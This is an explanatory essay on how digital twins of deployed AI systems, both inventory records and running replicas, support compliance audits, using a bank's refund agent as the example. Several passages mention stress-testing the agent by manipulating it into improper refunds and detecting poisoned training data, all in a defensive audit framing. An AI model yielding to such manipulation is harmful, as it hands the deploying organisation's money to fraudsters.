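# Digital twins of deployed AI systems for compliance audits: what a replica can test and what it cannot show about the model

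## AI deployments, audits and digital twins

A digital twin is a digital copy of a real system, kept up to date with data from that system. The idea comes from engineering, where the system is usually a machine such as a spacecraft or a jet fighter. Security researchers have since proposed a security digital twin for auditing. It holds the facts auditors need to judge a system's security, such as its components, settings, certificates and known vulnerabilities, and auditors can query it without disturbing the live service.

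It is less clear how well this works for AI. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so an auditor with a copy of the code and settings can work out most of what the program will do. An AI model gets most of its behaviour from training, and no configuration file contains it.

### A bank's support agent

A deployed AI system is a model together with the parts around it in use. Suppose a bank runs a customer-support agent on its website. The bank rents the agent's large language model, a program that has learned to continue a text by training on many others, from an AI company. A customer writes that a petrol station charged her £42 twice and asks for the second payment back.

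The serving software, the code that carries text to and from the model, first combines the customer's message, a list of the tools the agent can use, and the system prompt into one long text. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the bank's staff, perhaps two pages on tone, forbidden subjects and when to hand over to a person. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers set by training, to compute from this text a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then uses the scores and the sampling settings to pick one token. The best known setting is temperature, a number by which the software divides the scores before converting them into probabilities. If the two leading tokens have scores one point apart and the others have negligible probability, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88%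 at temperature 0.5. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete.

In this case the model's first output is a request to use a tool that searches card payments. The serving software checks that the agent has permission to see this customer's account, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model's next output is a request for a £42 refund. Only refunds above £100 need an employee's approval, so this one goes through without it. A filter scans the final reply for information that should not leave the bank, such as other people's account numbers, and a log records the prompt, the tool calls and the reply.

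People wrote nearly all of this deployment. Staff drafted the system prompt, engineers wrote the serving software and the tools, and somebody set the temperature and the £100 limit. Training produced the weights, and often the filter as well, since many filters are small trained models. The system generates the logs as it runs.

The written parts do not all work in the same way, though. The refund limit is code, so it stops a £150 refund whatever the model outputs. A line in the system prompt that forbids investment advice works only as far as the weights make the model follow it. An auditor can read both in a minute, but can be sure of the effect from reading alone only for the limit. The effect of the prompt line depends on learned behaviour, which is what the model does across inputs as a result of training, including inputs that nobody has tested.

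### Audits and controls

In a compliance audit, auditors collect evidence and judge whether an organisation meets a set of requirements. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list several sources for these requirements, including published standards, the organisation's own policies, and laws and regulations, which now include duties specific to AI. The guidelines also sort audits by who conducts them. The bank's own audit team might examine the support agent (a first-party audit), the bank might examine the AI company that supplies the model (second-party), or a certification body or regulator might examine the bank (third-party).

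Much of the work concerns controls, which are measures, such as access limits, approval steps or output filters, meant to prevent or detect failures. Every control has an objective, which AICPA (2019), the professional body of American accountants, ties to the risk that the control should mitigate. The £100 limit should mitigate the risk that the agent gives away large sums, by mistake or because a fraudster has talked it into doing so.

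Auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately, usually in terms taken from financial auditing. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, a control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it actually operates as designed.

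A control's design can be bad even when its operation is good, and vice versa. If the bank's software applies the limit to each refund separately, a customer who asks three times for £90 gets £270 without any employee seeing the case. Flawless operation does not make up for this bad design, a point that Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit* makes about audits of service providers. Suppose instead that the limit covers a customer's total for the month, but a software update in March switched off the approval step for six days. An auditor might find this failure in the logs, but not in the design documents.

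The PCAOB also ranks the ways of testing a control by the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least and is not sufficient alone, followed by observing the work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control, which produces the most. Tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one. The standard treats automated controls as generally lower in risk than manual ones if the company's general IT controls are effective. That presumption fits the refund limit. It seems hard to apply to the line in the system prompt, which is also automated but depends on a model that may answer the same question differently at different times.

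An auditor would re-perform the refund control by asking the agent for a £150 refund and checking whether the approval step appears, but deciding where to send that request is difficult.

### Why auditors avoid testing in production

Tests in production, the live service that real customers use, can break things. Koufos, Qureshi and colleagues observe in *Leveraging Digital Twin-as-a-Service Towards Continuous and Automated Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) that system scans, log collection and manual reviews of settings consume resources and slow operations, and cause downtime when auditors have to stop or isolate a component. In *Testing Production Systems Safely* (2009), Türpe and Eichler draw on their work as penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' consent to find weaknesses. They warn that tests might damage or disturb the system, its environment or its users, and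 they reduce the risk by choosing test cases carefully and isolating parts of the system.

The side effects are worse when the agent has tools, because a successful test has real consequences. If an auditor's invented complaint persuades the bank's agent to refund £90, the bank pays out real money. The agent might also freeze a card, email a real customer or open a case that an employee has to close. One such request would be tolerable, but the agent's answers vary from run to run, so auditors have to repeat each test many times. Every repetition takes computing time and some cleaning up.

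Personal data are also a concern, because a support agent's logs contain customers' names, balances and anything else they type. ISMS.online's *Ensuring Secure Information Systems During Audits* warns that audits can expose sensitive information in testing and development environments as well as in live ones. A copy of the bank's agent would therefore still carry this risk if the bank filled it with real customer records.

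Security standards reflect these concerns. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, testers and management should plan and agree any audit test on an operational system, according to the control quoted in High Table's *ISO 27001 Annex A 8.34 Protection of Information Systems During Audit Testing*. The US government's catalogue of security controls goes further in its guidance on testing changes to a system. According to the text in graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5*, organisations ensure that testing does not interfere with operations, and they may have to take the system offline or replicate it, as far as feasible, before they test. A bank is unlikely to close its support desk for an audit, so it would need to replicate the system instead.

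### Digital twins

Grieves (2019), in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, dates the first presentation of the digital twin model to October 2002. It was presented in the context of product lifecycle management, the practice of keeping a product's information together from design to disposal. John Vickers of NASA later gave the model its name. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, trace the idea back further, to the Apollo programme of the 1960s, for which NASA envisaged simulators that would continuously take in data and assess a spacecraft's health.

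*Digital Twin* (Grieves, 2014) describes a model with three parts: the physical product, the virtual product and the data connections between them. Much of the model's use is in comparing the two products, which is close to what an auditor does. For instance, a factory can record the torque on every bolt that fixes a fuel pump to an engine, and an engineer can compare the measured figures with the designed ones.

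Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) report in *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, written for the American standards institute NIST, that there is no generally agreed definition of a digital twin. They quote the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, which defines a twin as a virtual representation "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity". They also accept twins of things without a physical form, including computer programs, so an AI system can have a digital twin.

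Fidelity is how closely a replica matches the real system in the respects that matter for a given question. No twin contains everything. According to Grieves, the information a twin needs depends on its intended use, as does how often it needs fresh data, which may be much less often than in real time. Liu and David add that the model inside a twin is valid only under a limited set of conditions. A twin of the bank's agent could therefore be excellent for finding expired certificates but useless for testing whether customers can persuade the agent to give a refund.

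*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the most common way of classifying digital twins, by the direction in which data flow automatically. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the two simpler types with parts of a car.

| Type | Automatic data flow | In a car | For the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
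| Digital model | None | A computer-aided design drawing | A list of components that an employee updates by hand |
| Digital shadow | From the system to its copy | A dashboard display of speed and mileage | A record that refreshes whenever a setting changes |
| Digital twin | Both ways | A copy in which a changed engine setting also changes the engine | A copy in which a lower refund limit also lowers the live one |

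By this scale, many products and projects called digital twins are shadows or models. Kritzinger and colleagues found little manufacturing literature on full twins and more on the two simpler types. Liu and David note that people often call shadows twins, and that "digital twin" is now an umbrella term for all three. In 17 of the 34 studies reviewed in *Digital twins in tourism* (2025), data flowed only one way. In the other 17, the twin mostly influenced the real system indirectly, without automated control.

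An audit does not need the missing return link. A copy that could change the bank's live agent would give an attacker another way in, and an auditor should not change the system under examination. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about large computing infrastructure, where security concerns make it highly unlikely that a twin could control the real system. The security digital twin that Koufos and colleagues built in the EU-funded COBALT project takes in records from a computer network and is also closer to a shadow.

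*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that the scale's categories leave open what the digital copy consists of. For AI, this matters more than the data link. Two copies of the bank's agent could have the same link and differ in almost everything else. One might be an inventory replica, made only of records that an auditor can read and query, and the other a running replica, in which the model answers inputs, usually with simulated customers and tools. Security researchers already use twins that run. The survey *Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (2025) recommends twins where tests on live systems are impractical or risky, and describes one in which researchers staged an attack on the messages between machines to see whether the twin would detect it.

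An inventory replica is built around a bill of materials. In manufacturing, this is the list of parts that go into a product, and Grieves describes how the factory receives it with a list of the steps for making the product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components, typically with their versions and the other components on which each depends. When someone announces a flaw in widely used software, a company can search its lists to find which of its systems contain that software. Koufos and colleagues write theirs in CycloneDX, an open standard format that can also record cryptographic algorithms, known vulnerabilities and links between lists. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and their documentation. The bank's AIBOM would give the name and version of the rented model and, if the AI company supplies it, a hash of the weights,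 which is a short fingerprint computed from the weights file. The hash changes if any of the weights change, so an auditor can use it to check that the weights are the same as last year's, but the AIBOM doesn't show how the model will answer a customer.

### Three positions and four questions

There are three positions on how far a twin can support an audit of a system like the bank's. The first is that an inventory replica is enough, because audits examine components, settings and controls, and good records cover all of these. The second is that the replica must run the model, because an inventory doesn't show what behaviour the model has learned. The third is that the evidence must come from production, because the system works with its real customers, tools and data only there.

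They differ on four questions. The first is whether the inventory matches what is running. The second is whether a complete and accurate inventory determines what the model does. The third is whether behaviour in a running replica predicts behaviour in production, where the customers and refunds are real. The fourth is whether an audit has to establish that the bank has suitable controls, that those controls worked all year, or that the agent behaves acceptably.

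## The case for auditing from an inventory

An auditor can learn much of what they want to know about the bank's agent from records, without talking to the agent. This includes which version of the serving software is running, when the certificate that protects the link to the card-payments database expires, who can edit the system prompt, and above what sum a refund needs an employee's approval. The auditor needs up-to-date records and a way to search them, and supporters of the inventory replica think software can supply both.

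Koufos and colleagues object to ordinary audits partly because they disturb the service and partly because they are rare. When an organisation checks its systems only periodically, they point out, a vulnerability can go unnoticed between checks, but more frequent checks put more strain on the same systems. Yet organisations want frequent checks. Koufos and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 52% of respondents considered frequent audits the most important governance activity, as well as the EU's NIS-2 directive on cybersecurity, which requires rigorous audits.

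An inventory allows frequent audits without frequent disruption to the live system. Once the records are in a replica, five auditors can search it on the same afternoon without slowing customers' chats. They will also get the same answer to the same question, which they might not if each asked the agent. Because a search uses very few resources, the bank can check all of its certificates every night instead of a sample once a year.

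An inventory also reveals some problems that no conversation with the agent would. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 that was hidden in more than 10 million software projects because they depended on the same component. If the bank's serving software contained that component, the agent's answers to customers would not change, but a list of components would immediately show the danger.

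### From live hosts to a searchable twin

Koufos and colleagues' design, Security Digital Twin-as-a-Service (SDT-aaS), shows what building such a replica requires. "As a service" means an organisation can order a twin when it needs one and delete it afterwards, which avoids the cost of mirroring the whole network all the time.

The process starts with an audit profile, which sets the scope of the audit. A program called the Audit Management System finds the hosts (computers on the network) within this scope, stores a map of their connections in a database, and profiles each host and the items of interest on it. For the bank's agent, the scope might include the server that runs the serving software, the card-payments database and the machine on which staff edit the system prompt.

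The Audit Management System then deploys evidence collectors to these hosts. A collector is a small program that searches its host for facts relevant to security and for the connections between them. It looks for digital certificates, cryptographic libraries and the algorithms in use. It reads security settings, including those of the operating system's kernel, and logs of logins and encryption failures. It also lists software projects in languages such as Java and Python, along with the outside libraries they depend on.

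This method does touch the live system. The collectors run on production hosts, use some processor time, and need permission to read certificates, settings and logs, which would make them attractive to attackers. The advantage is that they read each host once for all auditors and do not attack or isolate anything. Koufos and colleagues call the method non-intrusive, but they did not report how much load the collectors put on the hosts.

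Next, the Audit Management System turns the facts into bills of materials in the CycloneDX 1.6 format. Besides SBOMs, it writes a cryptography bill of materials (CBOM), which arranges algorithms, protocols and related items in a hierarchy, so an auditor can find everything that relies on an outdated algorithm. A Vulnerability Exploitability Exchange (VEX) document covers known vulnerabilities, using an internal database of published flaws and their severity scores. Links between the documents connect, for example, a flaw to the component that contains it.

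The list of vulnerabilities is therefore limited by what the database contains. It cannot include unpublished flaws or kinds of weakness that such databases do not cover, such as a support agent's susceptibility to emotional appeals.

The SDT Manager, the program that creates and updates twins, receives the bills of materials in a web request. It starts a new twin as an isolated software package on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many such packages. It then passes the data to the twin's controller, which builds the stored representation, a record of each asset's state over time. The prototype stores this record in Eclipse Ditto, an open-source platform for digital twins. Once the SDT Manager confirms that the twin is ready, compliance tools can query it through the controller, subject to access rules.

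Updating an existing twin is a shorter process than creating one. When something on the network changes, or the auditors change the scope, the Audit Management System sends new data to the SDT Manager, which passes them to the twin. The twin stays current only if the collectors detect the change.

SDT-aaS produces an inventory replica in the strict sense. If a collector reads the refund limit from a settings file, the twin will record the limit as £100. But the twin has no refund tool or approval step, so nobody can test how it handles a £150 refund. In the PCAOB's ranking of tests, querying the twin would count as inspecting documents, one step below re-performing the control.

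### The timing experiment

Koufos and colleagues timed how long the SDT Manager took to create a twin of each of two test networks. The small one had a few users and a single server with typical services. The larger one imitated a small or medium-sized business, with a web server, mail servers, the company's own online application, several small Java services and a couple of developer machines. They created each twin 50 times on a virtual machine with eight processors and 16 GB of memory.

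The small network's twin took 5.78 seconds on average, and every run fell between 5.61 and 5.96 seconds. The business network's twin took 5.86 seconds, only 80 milliseconds more, and its data filled a few megabytes.

For the web server, the twin listed 29 components, eight cryptographic algorithms, one certificate and 24 known vulnerabilities. For the mail server, it listed four components, nine algorithms, one certificate and no known vulnerabilities. Of the 196 vulnerabilities in the business network, 153 were on users' machines, so an auditor could see within a minute where to start.

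The timings are a poor guide to how long an audit would take. Timing began with the request to the SDT Manager, after the collectors had gathered the records, so six seconds is the time taken to load existing records into a new twin. Starting the software package probably took most of that time, since the larger network added so little. The business network also had only 123 components, far fewer than a bank would have, and Koufos and colleagues leave large-scale studies to future work.

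The experiment did not test whether the findings were correct, for instance whether the web server had those 24 vulnerabilities and no others. It also did not measure how fast a twin goes out of date on a busy network, or compare an audit based on the twin with one done by hand. Neither network contained an AI model. The results therefore support the claim that inventory replicas are quick to create and small to store, but they do not show whether auditors who use them reach the right conclusions.

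### From records to findings

Auditing from a searchable set of records requires somebody to compare the records with the requirements. Compliance-as-code automates part of this comparison. Staff write requirements as rules, such as "no certificate expires within 30 days" or "the approval limit is at most £100", and a program checks them whenever the records change. A requirement that the agent treat customers fairly is harder to write as a rule of this kind.

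In a 2021 paper, *Automation of security and privacy controls for efficient information security management*, Gill, Zavarsky and Swar estimated that software can handle 47.9% of the high-impact controls in the US government's catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. Their estimate, which Koufos and colleagues cite, is the best known in this literature. Gill, Zavarsky and Swar added that people must still intervene, and that automation depends on strict conditions, such as machine-readable definitions of an organisation's assets.

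NIST sounds more optimistic. In 2017 it introduced a method to support automated assessment of "most" of the security controls in the same catalogue. This need not conflict with the estimate by Gill, Zavarsky and Swar, who asked which controls organisations can automate fully. NIST splits each control into smaller statements for assessors to check, so software might settle two statements and leave another to a person. Progress has been slow. According to NIST's *Automation Support for Control Assessments* (2023), four volumes of the method, including the overview, had appeared by December 2023, with more in development.

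Neither estimate can be used directly as a share of the bank's audit. Both give every control equal weight, so one on password length counts as much as one on payments. They also concern a general security catalogue, which has plenty that applies to the server, the database and the staff accounts but covers less of what the agent may promise a customer.

Software can exchange the results of such checks only if everyone writes them in the same format. NIST's candidate is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which defines several types of document. A catalogue lists controls, and a profile selects the ones that apply to a system. A component definition describes how a part of the system implements a control, and a system security plan does the same for the whole system. An assessment plan sets out the tests, assessment results record their outcomes, and a plan of action tracks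 repairs. For the bank, the component definition would name the approval service that enforces the £100 limit, and the results would include the date a program last compared the setting with the policy.

Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues argue in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) for extending OSCAL to AI, partly because FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, already mandates it. But FedRAMP reports that it processed more than 100 authorisations under its older procedure, Rev5, in 2025, and that no submission used OSCAL. Companies had been able to use the format since 2021, and FedRAMP's office shut down its OSCAL work in 2025, according to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026).

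This history is evidence against the claim that machine-readable audits are cheap. FedRAMP observes that industry is usually quick to adopt whatever reduces cost, but companies showed little interest. One reason may be that officials still read the submissions by hand, so companies that wrote for machines did extra work for no benefit. FedRAMP also cites a 1990 NIST report, which warned that federal security plans might be "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement", and a well-formatted data file can have the same fault.

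FedRAMP has since changed the incentives. Its new procedure, FedRAMP 20x, left the pilot stage in June 2026, and a consolidated set of rules becomes mandatory for all participants on 1 January 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). FedRAMP (2026) now requires data files to follow its schemas wherever a rule supplies one, and FedScoop reported that companies must update their certification packages automatically as their systems change. In the second phase of the pilot, FedRAMP found that machine-readable submissions with consistent schemas significantly sped up review. This finding is good evidence for the inventory position because it comes from real certifications.

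But the new procedure also limits the use of records as evidence. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, from the pilot, required companies to run automated checks at least every seven days, or every three days for some services. It also barred assessors from relying on screenshots, configuration dumps or other static output, except to judge the process that generates them. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of the final rules, still emphasizes the system itself. It requires assessors to verify that a company's actual security measures match the documented ones, by reading the underlying code where appropriate.

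A bill of materials that the bank exports in January and an auditor reads in June is a configuration dump. To satisfy rules like these, an auditor who used a security digital twin would have to examine the collectors as well as the records. The auditor would check whether the collectors reach every host in scope, whether they read the file that the serving software actually uses or an old copy, and whether an employee could edit the output before it reaches the twin. Because the collectors are software that people wrote, an auditor can check all this by ordinary means. The audit would then take longer than six seconds, but an auditor who has established that the collectors work need not repeat the whole check each time the twin updates.

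### What a bill of materials records about a model

Everything so far would apply equally to a bank without AI. Extending the method to the support agent requires inventory fields for models and data, which the two main formats now have. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added fields for datasets and model cards in version 1.5, in June 2023. A model card is a short document describing a model's intended uses, training and limitations. SPDX, which began in 2011 as a format for tracking software packages and their licences, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0.

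In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about 50 minimum elements for an AIBOM, divided into seven groups. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries took part. These elements are in addition to those that any SBOM should have.

| Group | What it covers | Example for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who made the list, when and with which tool | The collector's version and the date of its last run |
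| System | Components, version, data flows, intended use | The model, the refund tool and the link to card payments |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods, limitations, licence | The rented model's name and version |
| Datasets | Origin, content, sensitivity, hash, licence | A description of the training data, if the AI company gives one |
| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system | The serving software's libraries |
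| Security | Controls, certifications, sources on known vulnerabilities | Access limits and the output filter |
| Performance | Security benchmarks and measures such as uptime | A score for resistance to manipulation |

With a complete list of this kind, the bank could find out within minutes whether it uses a model reported as compromised, whether a licence forbids commercial use, or whether the training data contained medical records. When the AI company replaces the model, the auditors would see from the change of version that last year's tests were run on a different model.

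The list fits a rented model less well than one the bank runs itself. Computing a hash of the weights requires the weights file, and under the guidelines, an author without access to it should enter the value as unknown. The list also has no separate element for the system prompt, although the bank's staff wrote it and changes to it can alter every reply. The bank could add a hash of the prompt, since the group describes its list as a minimum that industries may extend.

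Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, support AIBOMs but doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum. The guidelines are not mandatory, and some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that one bank could write "output filter" and another three pages, which software cannot compare. Friedman and Leiserson want a smaller set of fields that companies can fill in consistently today. They would also combine the AIBOM with a full SBOM that includes the software connecting an agent to its tools. This seems essential for the support agent, because its refund tool sends money out of the bank.

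Readers have to take most of the statements in these formats on trust. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) try to make such statements verifiable in *TAIBOM*. In their Trusted AI Bill of Materials, every item has a hash and a digital signature and links back to its sources. The training data and training code lead to a trained system, which produces the weights. The weights link to a configuration, which forms the deployed system together with the code that runs the model. An auditor can compare the hashes of the weights and configuration on the server with the signed values, and follow the links back to the datasets.

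Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM, which they designed, with CycloneDX, SPDX and model cards on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering, and tracing the effects of a software flaw. They rate TAIBOM best on all four, but they are comparing the features of their own design with those of others, and they did not measure how often each method catches a real attack. TAIBOM's ability to detect poisoned data is also limited, because a hash reveals only changes made after it was computed. Malicious examples that were in the dataset from the start would receive a valid signature. Safronov and colleagues warn that "trusted" in their sense does not necessarily mean secure.

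Software can fill in many of the fields automatically. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small programs run in the same software container as the analysis. They list its dependencies, intercept the loading of the model, record the model's architecture and settings, look up known flaws, and attach a hash of the results to the AIBOM. The record includes details of the model's run that a list compiled by hand might omit, such as batch size, processor type and numerical precision.

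Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% fidelity in reproducing results, 96.2% precision in matching vulnerabilities, and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. Unlike the timings for SDT-aaS, these figures help show whether the records are accurate. The main test, run in a simulated research environment, used a model that predicts cancer outcomes by combining many decision trees. A bank's support agent holds open-ended conversations and calls outside tools, so the bank could not expect the same figures. The bank also could not intercept the loading of a model that runs on the AI company's computers.

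Companies may not fill in these fields completely or truthfully. But even in a complete and accurate AIBOM, only the few fields that contain test results, such as the G7's security benchmarks, would give an auditor evidence of how the model behaves.

### COBALT's trial on a vision system

Koufos and colleagues built their twin for the COBALT project, which planned from the start to cover AI. According to *Certification for Cybersecurity in EU ICT using Decentralized Digital Twinning*, a page in the EU's CORDIS database of research projects, COBALT aimed for a common certification model across industries, including factories that use AI. Security digital twins would "model and verify system behaviors" and support certification in real time. These aims are more ambitious than the published prototype, which stores and updates records.

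The project later tried its framework on an industrial system that uses AI to find defects in images. CTTC's *Certified, Secure and Green Networks for the AI Era* briefly describes the trial. CTTC is a Catalan research centre that took part in COBALT, and two of its researchers co-wrote the SDT-aaS paper. The framework combined Clouditor, which collects evidence from cloud systems, with AIShield, a tool for assessing AI. Auditors could see in real time where the system failed to comply with the EUCS AI Extension Profile, which adds requirements for AI to the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services.

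CTTC calls the validation successful and concludes that security is a measurable, certifiable metric. But it does not report how many requirements were checked, how many failures were found, or how the results compared with those of auditors who examined the same system by other means. The trial does suggest that a single display can combine evidence about AI with evidence about the cloud systems around it. COBALT also added a special tool for the AI rather than relying only on general evidence collectors.

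COBALT was due to end on 31 October 2026, according to CTTC, but its final results do not seem to be public. In June 2026, the latest report on CORDIS covered the period up to April 2025, and the deliverables CORDIS listed in May were mainly plans, designs and specifications. Until the project publishes measurements, its trial is weak evidence that the method works for AI. It would be even weaker evidence for the bank, because an inspection system has a narrow task with a right answer, such as whether a part is cracked, while a customer can type anything to a support agent.

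### Test results as records

An inventory can contain the results of behavioural tests, which is a good reply to the complaint that records leave out behaviour. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes how this might work for a security-monitoring product with an AI component. The component has its own entry in the inventory because it can fail a legal requirement even if the rest of the product complies. The entry includes a model card and a hash of the playbooks that set out the component's responses. The inventory also holds the results of earlier penetration tests and kill-switch tests. Some of its evidence comes from scanners that read code, and some from scanners that probe the running product.

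Cilla Ugarte and colleagues generate such results automatically. They add 16 properties to OSCAL that let a control specify a metric, a threshold, a justification for the threshold, and what should happen if the model fails. One of their controls requires a disparate impact by gender of at least 0.8. Disparate impact is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. The justification for this threshold is the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American employment law. While a developer trains or runs the model, seven probes collect evidence, including hashes of the data and weights, a bill of materials, and details of the hardware. Another part of the software computes the metrics and writes the results in OSCAL.

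The first test used a simple credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Before training, the software checked the data for imbalances. The disparate impact by age was 0.286, well below the required 0.50, so the software recorded a risk and opened a repair item. In its strictest mode, it would have stopped training.

The developers also corrected for gender by giving each applicant the weight P(g)·P(y)/P(g,y), where g is the applicant's group and y the outcome. If gender and outcome were independent, every weight would be 1. But 35.16% of women and 27.68% of men had the positive label, against 30% of all applicants, so a woman with that label counted as 0.30/0.3516, or 0.85 of a case, and a man with it counted as 1.08. After training, the model's rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only 0.012, and its accuracy was 79.5%. The problem with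 age remained because the weights corrected only for gender.

Unlike a list of components, the record gives an auditor the metric, the threshold, the reason for the threshold and the result, all tied to a particular set of weights. A well-formed record can still contain an error. In this example, the paper's table of results gives the disparate impact by gender as 0.818, which passes the threshold of 0.80, but the rates in its text work out to 0.787, which fails.

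A more serious problem may be that the metric counts the wrong outcome. The four-fifths rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, but the outcome labelled positive seems to be a bad credit risk, since bad risks make up 30% of this dataset. For good risks the ratio would be about 0.90, which passes comfortably. A file with any of these three figures could satisfy the official OSCAL schema, so an auditor still has to check what the software measured.

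The second test is closer to the bank's situation because it used a model that someone else had trained. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues downloaded a model that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans and checked its accuracy separately for patients of different ages and genders. The software produced 37 rows of results and a bill of materials listing 47 dependencies of the main imaging library. The researchers do not give the scores, so this test mainly shows that the same software can handle a very different model. They also had the weights file and could compute its hash, which the bank cannot do with a model it rents.

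Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have not tried the method on large language models, and they cover only the period before a system goes on the market. The lead author founded the company that develops the software. The bank could still keep a similar record for the support agent, but it would have to choose metrics for conversations, which is harder than counting approved loans.

Suppose testers try to talk the agent into improper refunds in 1,000 conversations and succeed in 12. The inventory could record this result with the model version, a hash of the system prompt and the date. If someone later edits the prompt, its hash will no longer match the recorded one, and an auditor can see that the result belongs to an older version of the agent. The result is easy to store, but testers need a working agent to obtain it.

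## The case for a replica that runs the model

The testers in that example need an agent that answers, and the live one is a poor choice, so the second position is that the bank should build a copy in which the model runs. The main argument is that many of an AI system's controls do nothing until the model produces output. The output filter needs a reply to scan, the approval step appears only after the model requests a refund above £100, and the system prompt's ban on investment advice takes effect, if at all, in the wording of an answer. With a running replica, an auditor can re-perform these controls instead of only reading about them.

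*Digital Twin AI Validation* (2026), by CybExer, a company that sells such replicas, recommends testing the model together with its tools, data access and identities. A model may respond differently when a user rephrases a request or manipulates it over several messages. The method is still new. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places validation of an agent's capabilities and controls before release, but notes that this stage has fewer established technical practices than others.

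### Building a running replica

The builders first copy everything that shapes the model's output: the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the serving software. They also keep the real tool definitions, the short descriptions given to the model of what each tool does and what inputs it takes.

Replicas that run the model usually replace its tools. Besides the risk to real customers' data, *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to run large tests on live tools: the services limit the number of requests, and many have no isolated version for testing. The researchers, who work for the communications company Dialpad, took 281 tool definitions from its production catalogue and had a language model write the tools' replies.

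Guardrails AI explains that its simulator, Snowglobe, intercepts calls to tools that a developer has marked in the agent's code. The marks have no effect in normal operation. During a simulation, Snowglobe receives the agent's request and composes a reply from the tool's output format, the inputs and the conversation so far. The agent then continues as if the reply had come from the real tool. In the petrol station case, the search would return two invented payments of £42, the refund tool would return an invented confirmation, and no money would move. Tools that work with any input, such as a calculator, can still run normally during a simulation.

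Simulated replies can be too vague. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. The baseline simulator returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. A simulator written as code did much better. Vague errors could matter at the bank, because an agent might retry after "error" but call an employee after "account frozen". Testers can also specify the failures they want, for instance with the error settings in Google's *Environment simulation*.

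The replica also needs simulated customers. Fixed scripts are the simplest option, but if the agent asks a new question, a scripted "yes" or "that one" may make no sense. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta replaces the script with a language model that plays the customer. The model works from a real conversation and must express everything the original customer wanted without adding any new request. It answers the agent's questions only from a file of known facts, in which synthetic values replace redacted ones. Luo and Gao do not assume that this simulated customer is equivalent to a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators and reports that the simulated users made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates.

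Finally, the builders isolate the replica and remove identifying information from its data. *The CYBER-BRIDGE project* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the EU-funded project of that name, describes a replica of the platform's back end that holds only de-identified data and cannot reach operational customers' systems. The project uses it to train security staff, but a replica of the bank's agent would need the same two properties.

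Another language model then usually marks the thousands of conversations. Laskar and colleagues had five such judges mark 17 models on 500 scenarios. All five ranked GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. A simpler rule-based check, which mainly tested whether the agent had called the required tools and finished the conversation, passed it 90.6% of the time. An auditor could therefore trust the ranking more than any of the pass rates.

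Luo and Gao measure judges by their true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One panel had been in production for over a year when auditors first measured how well it detected failures caused by the model. It scored −0.022, and reached 0.550 after repeated corrections. An auditor who relies on automated judges therefore has to test them too.

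### What simulated tools leave untested

A replica of this kind stops at the tool boundary, the point where the agent hands a request to another system. Whether it tests the £100 refund limit depends on where the bank enforces it. If the serving software checks the amount before it calls the refund tool, the check runs in the replica as it does in production. If the payments system checks the amount, the replica substitutes a simulated reply for the check. Whether the simulator approves or refuses a £150 refund, its reply is not evidence about the real limit.

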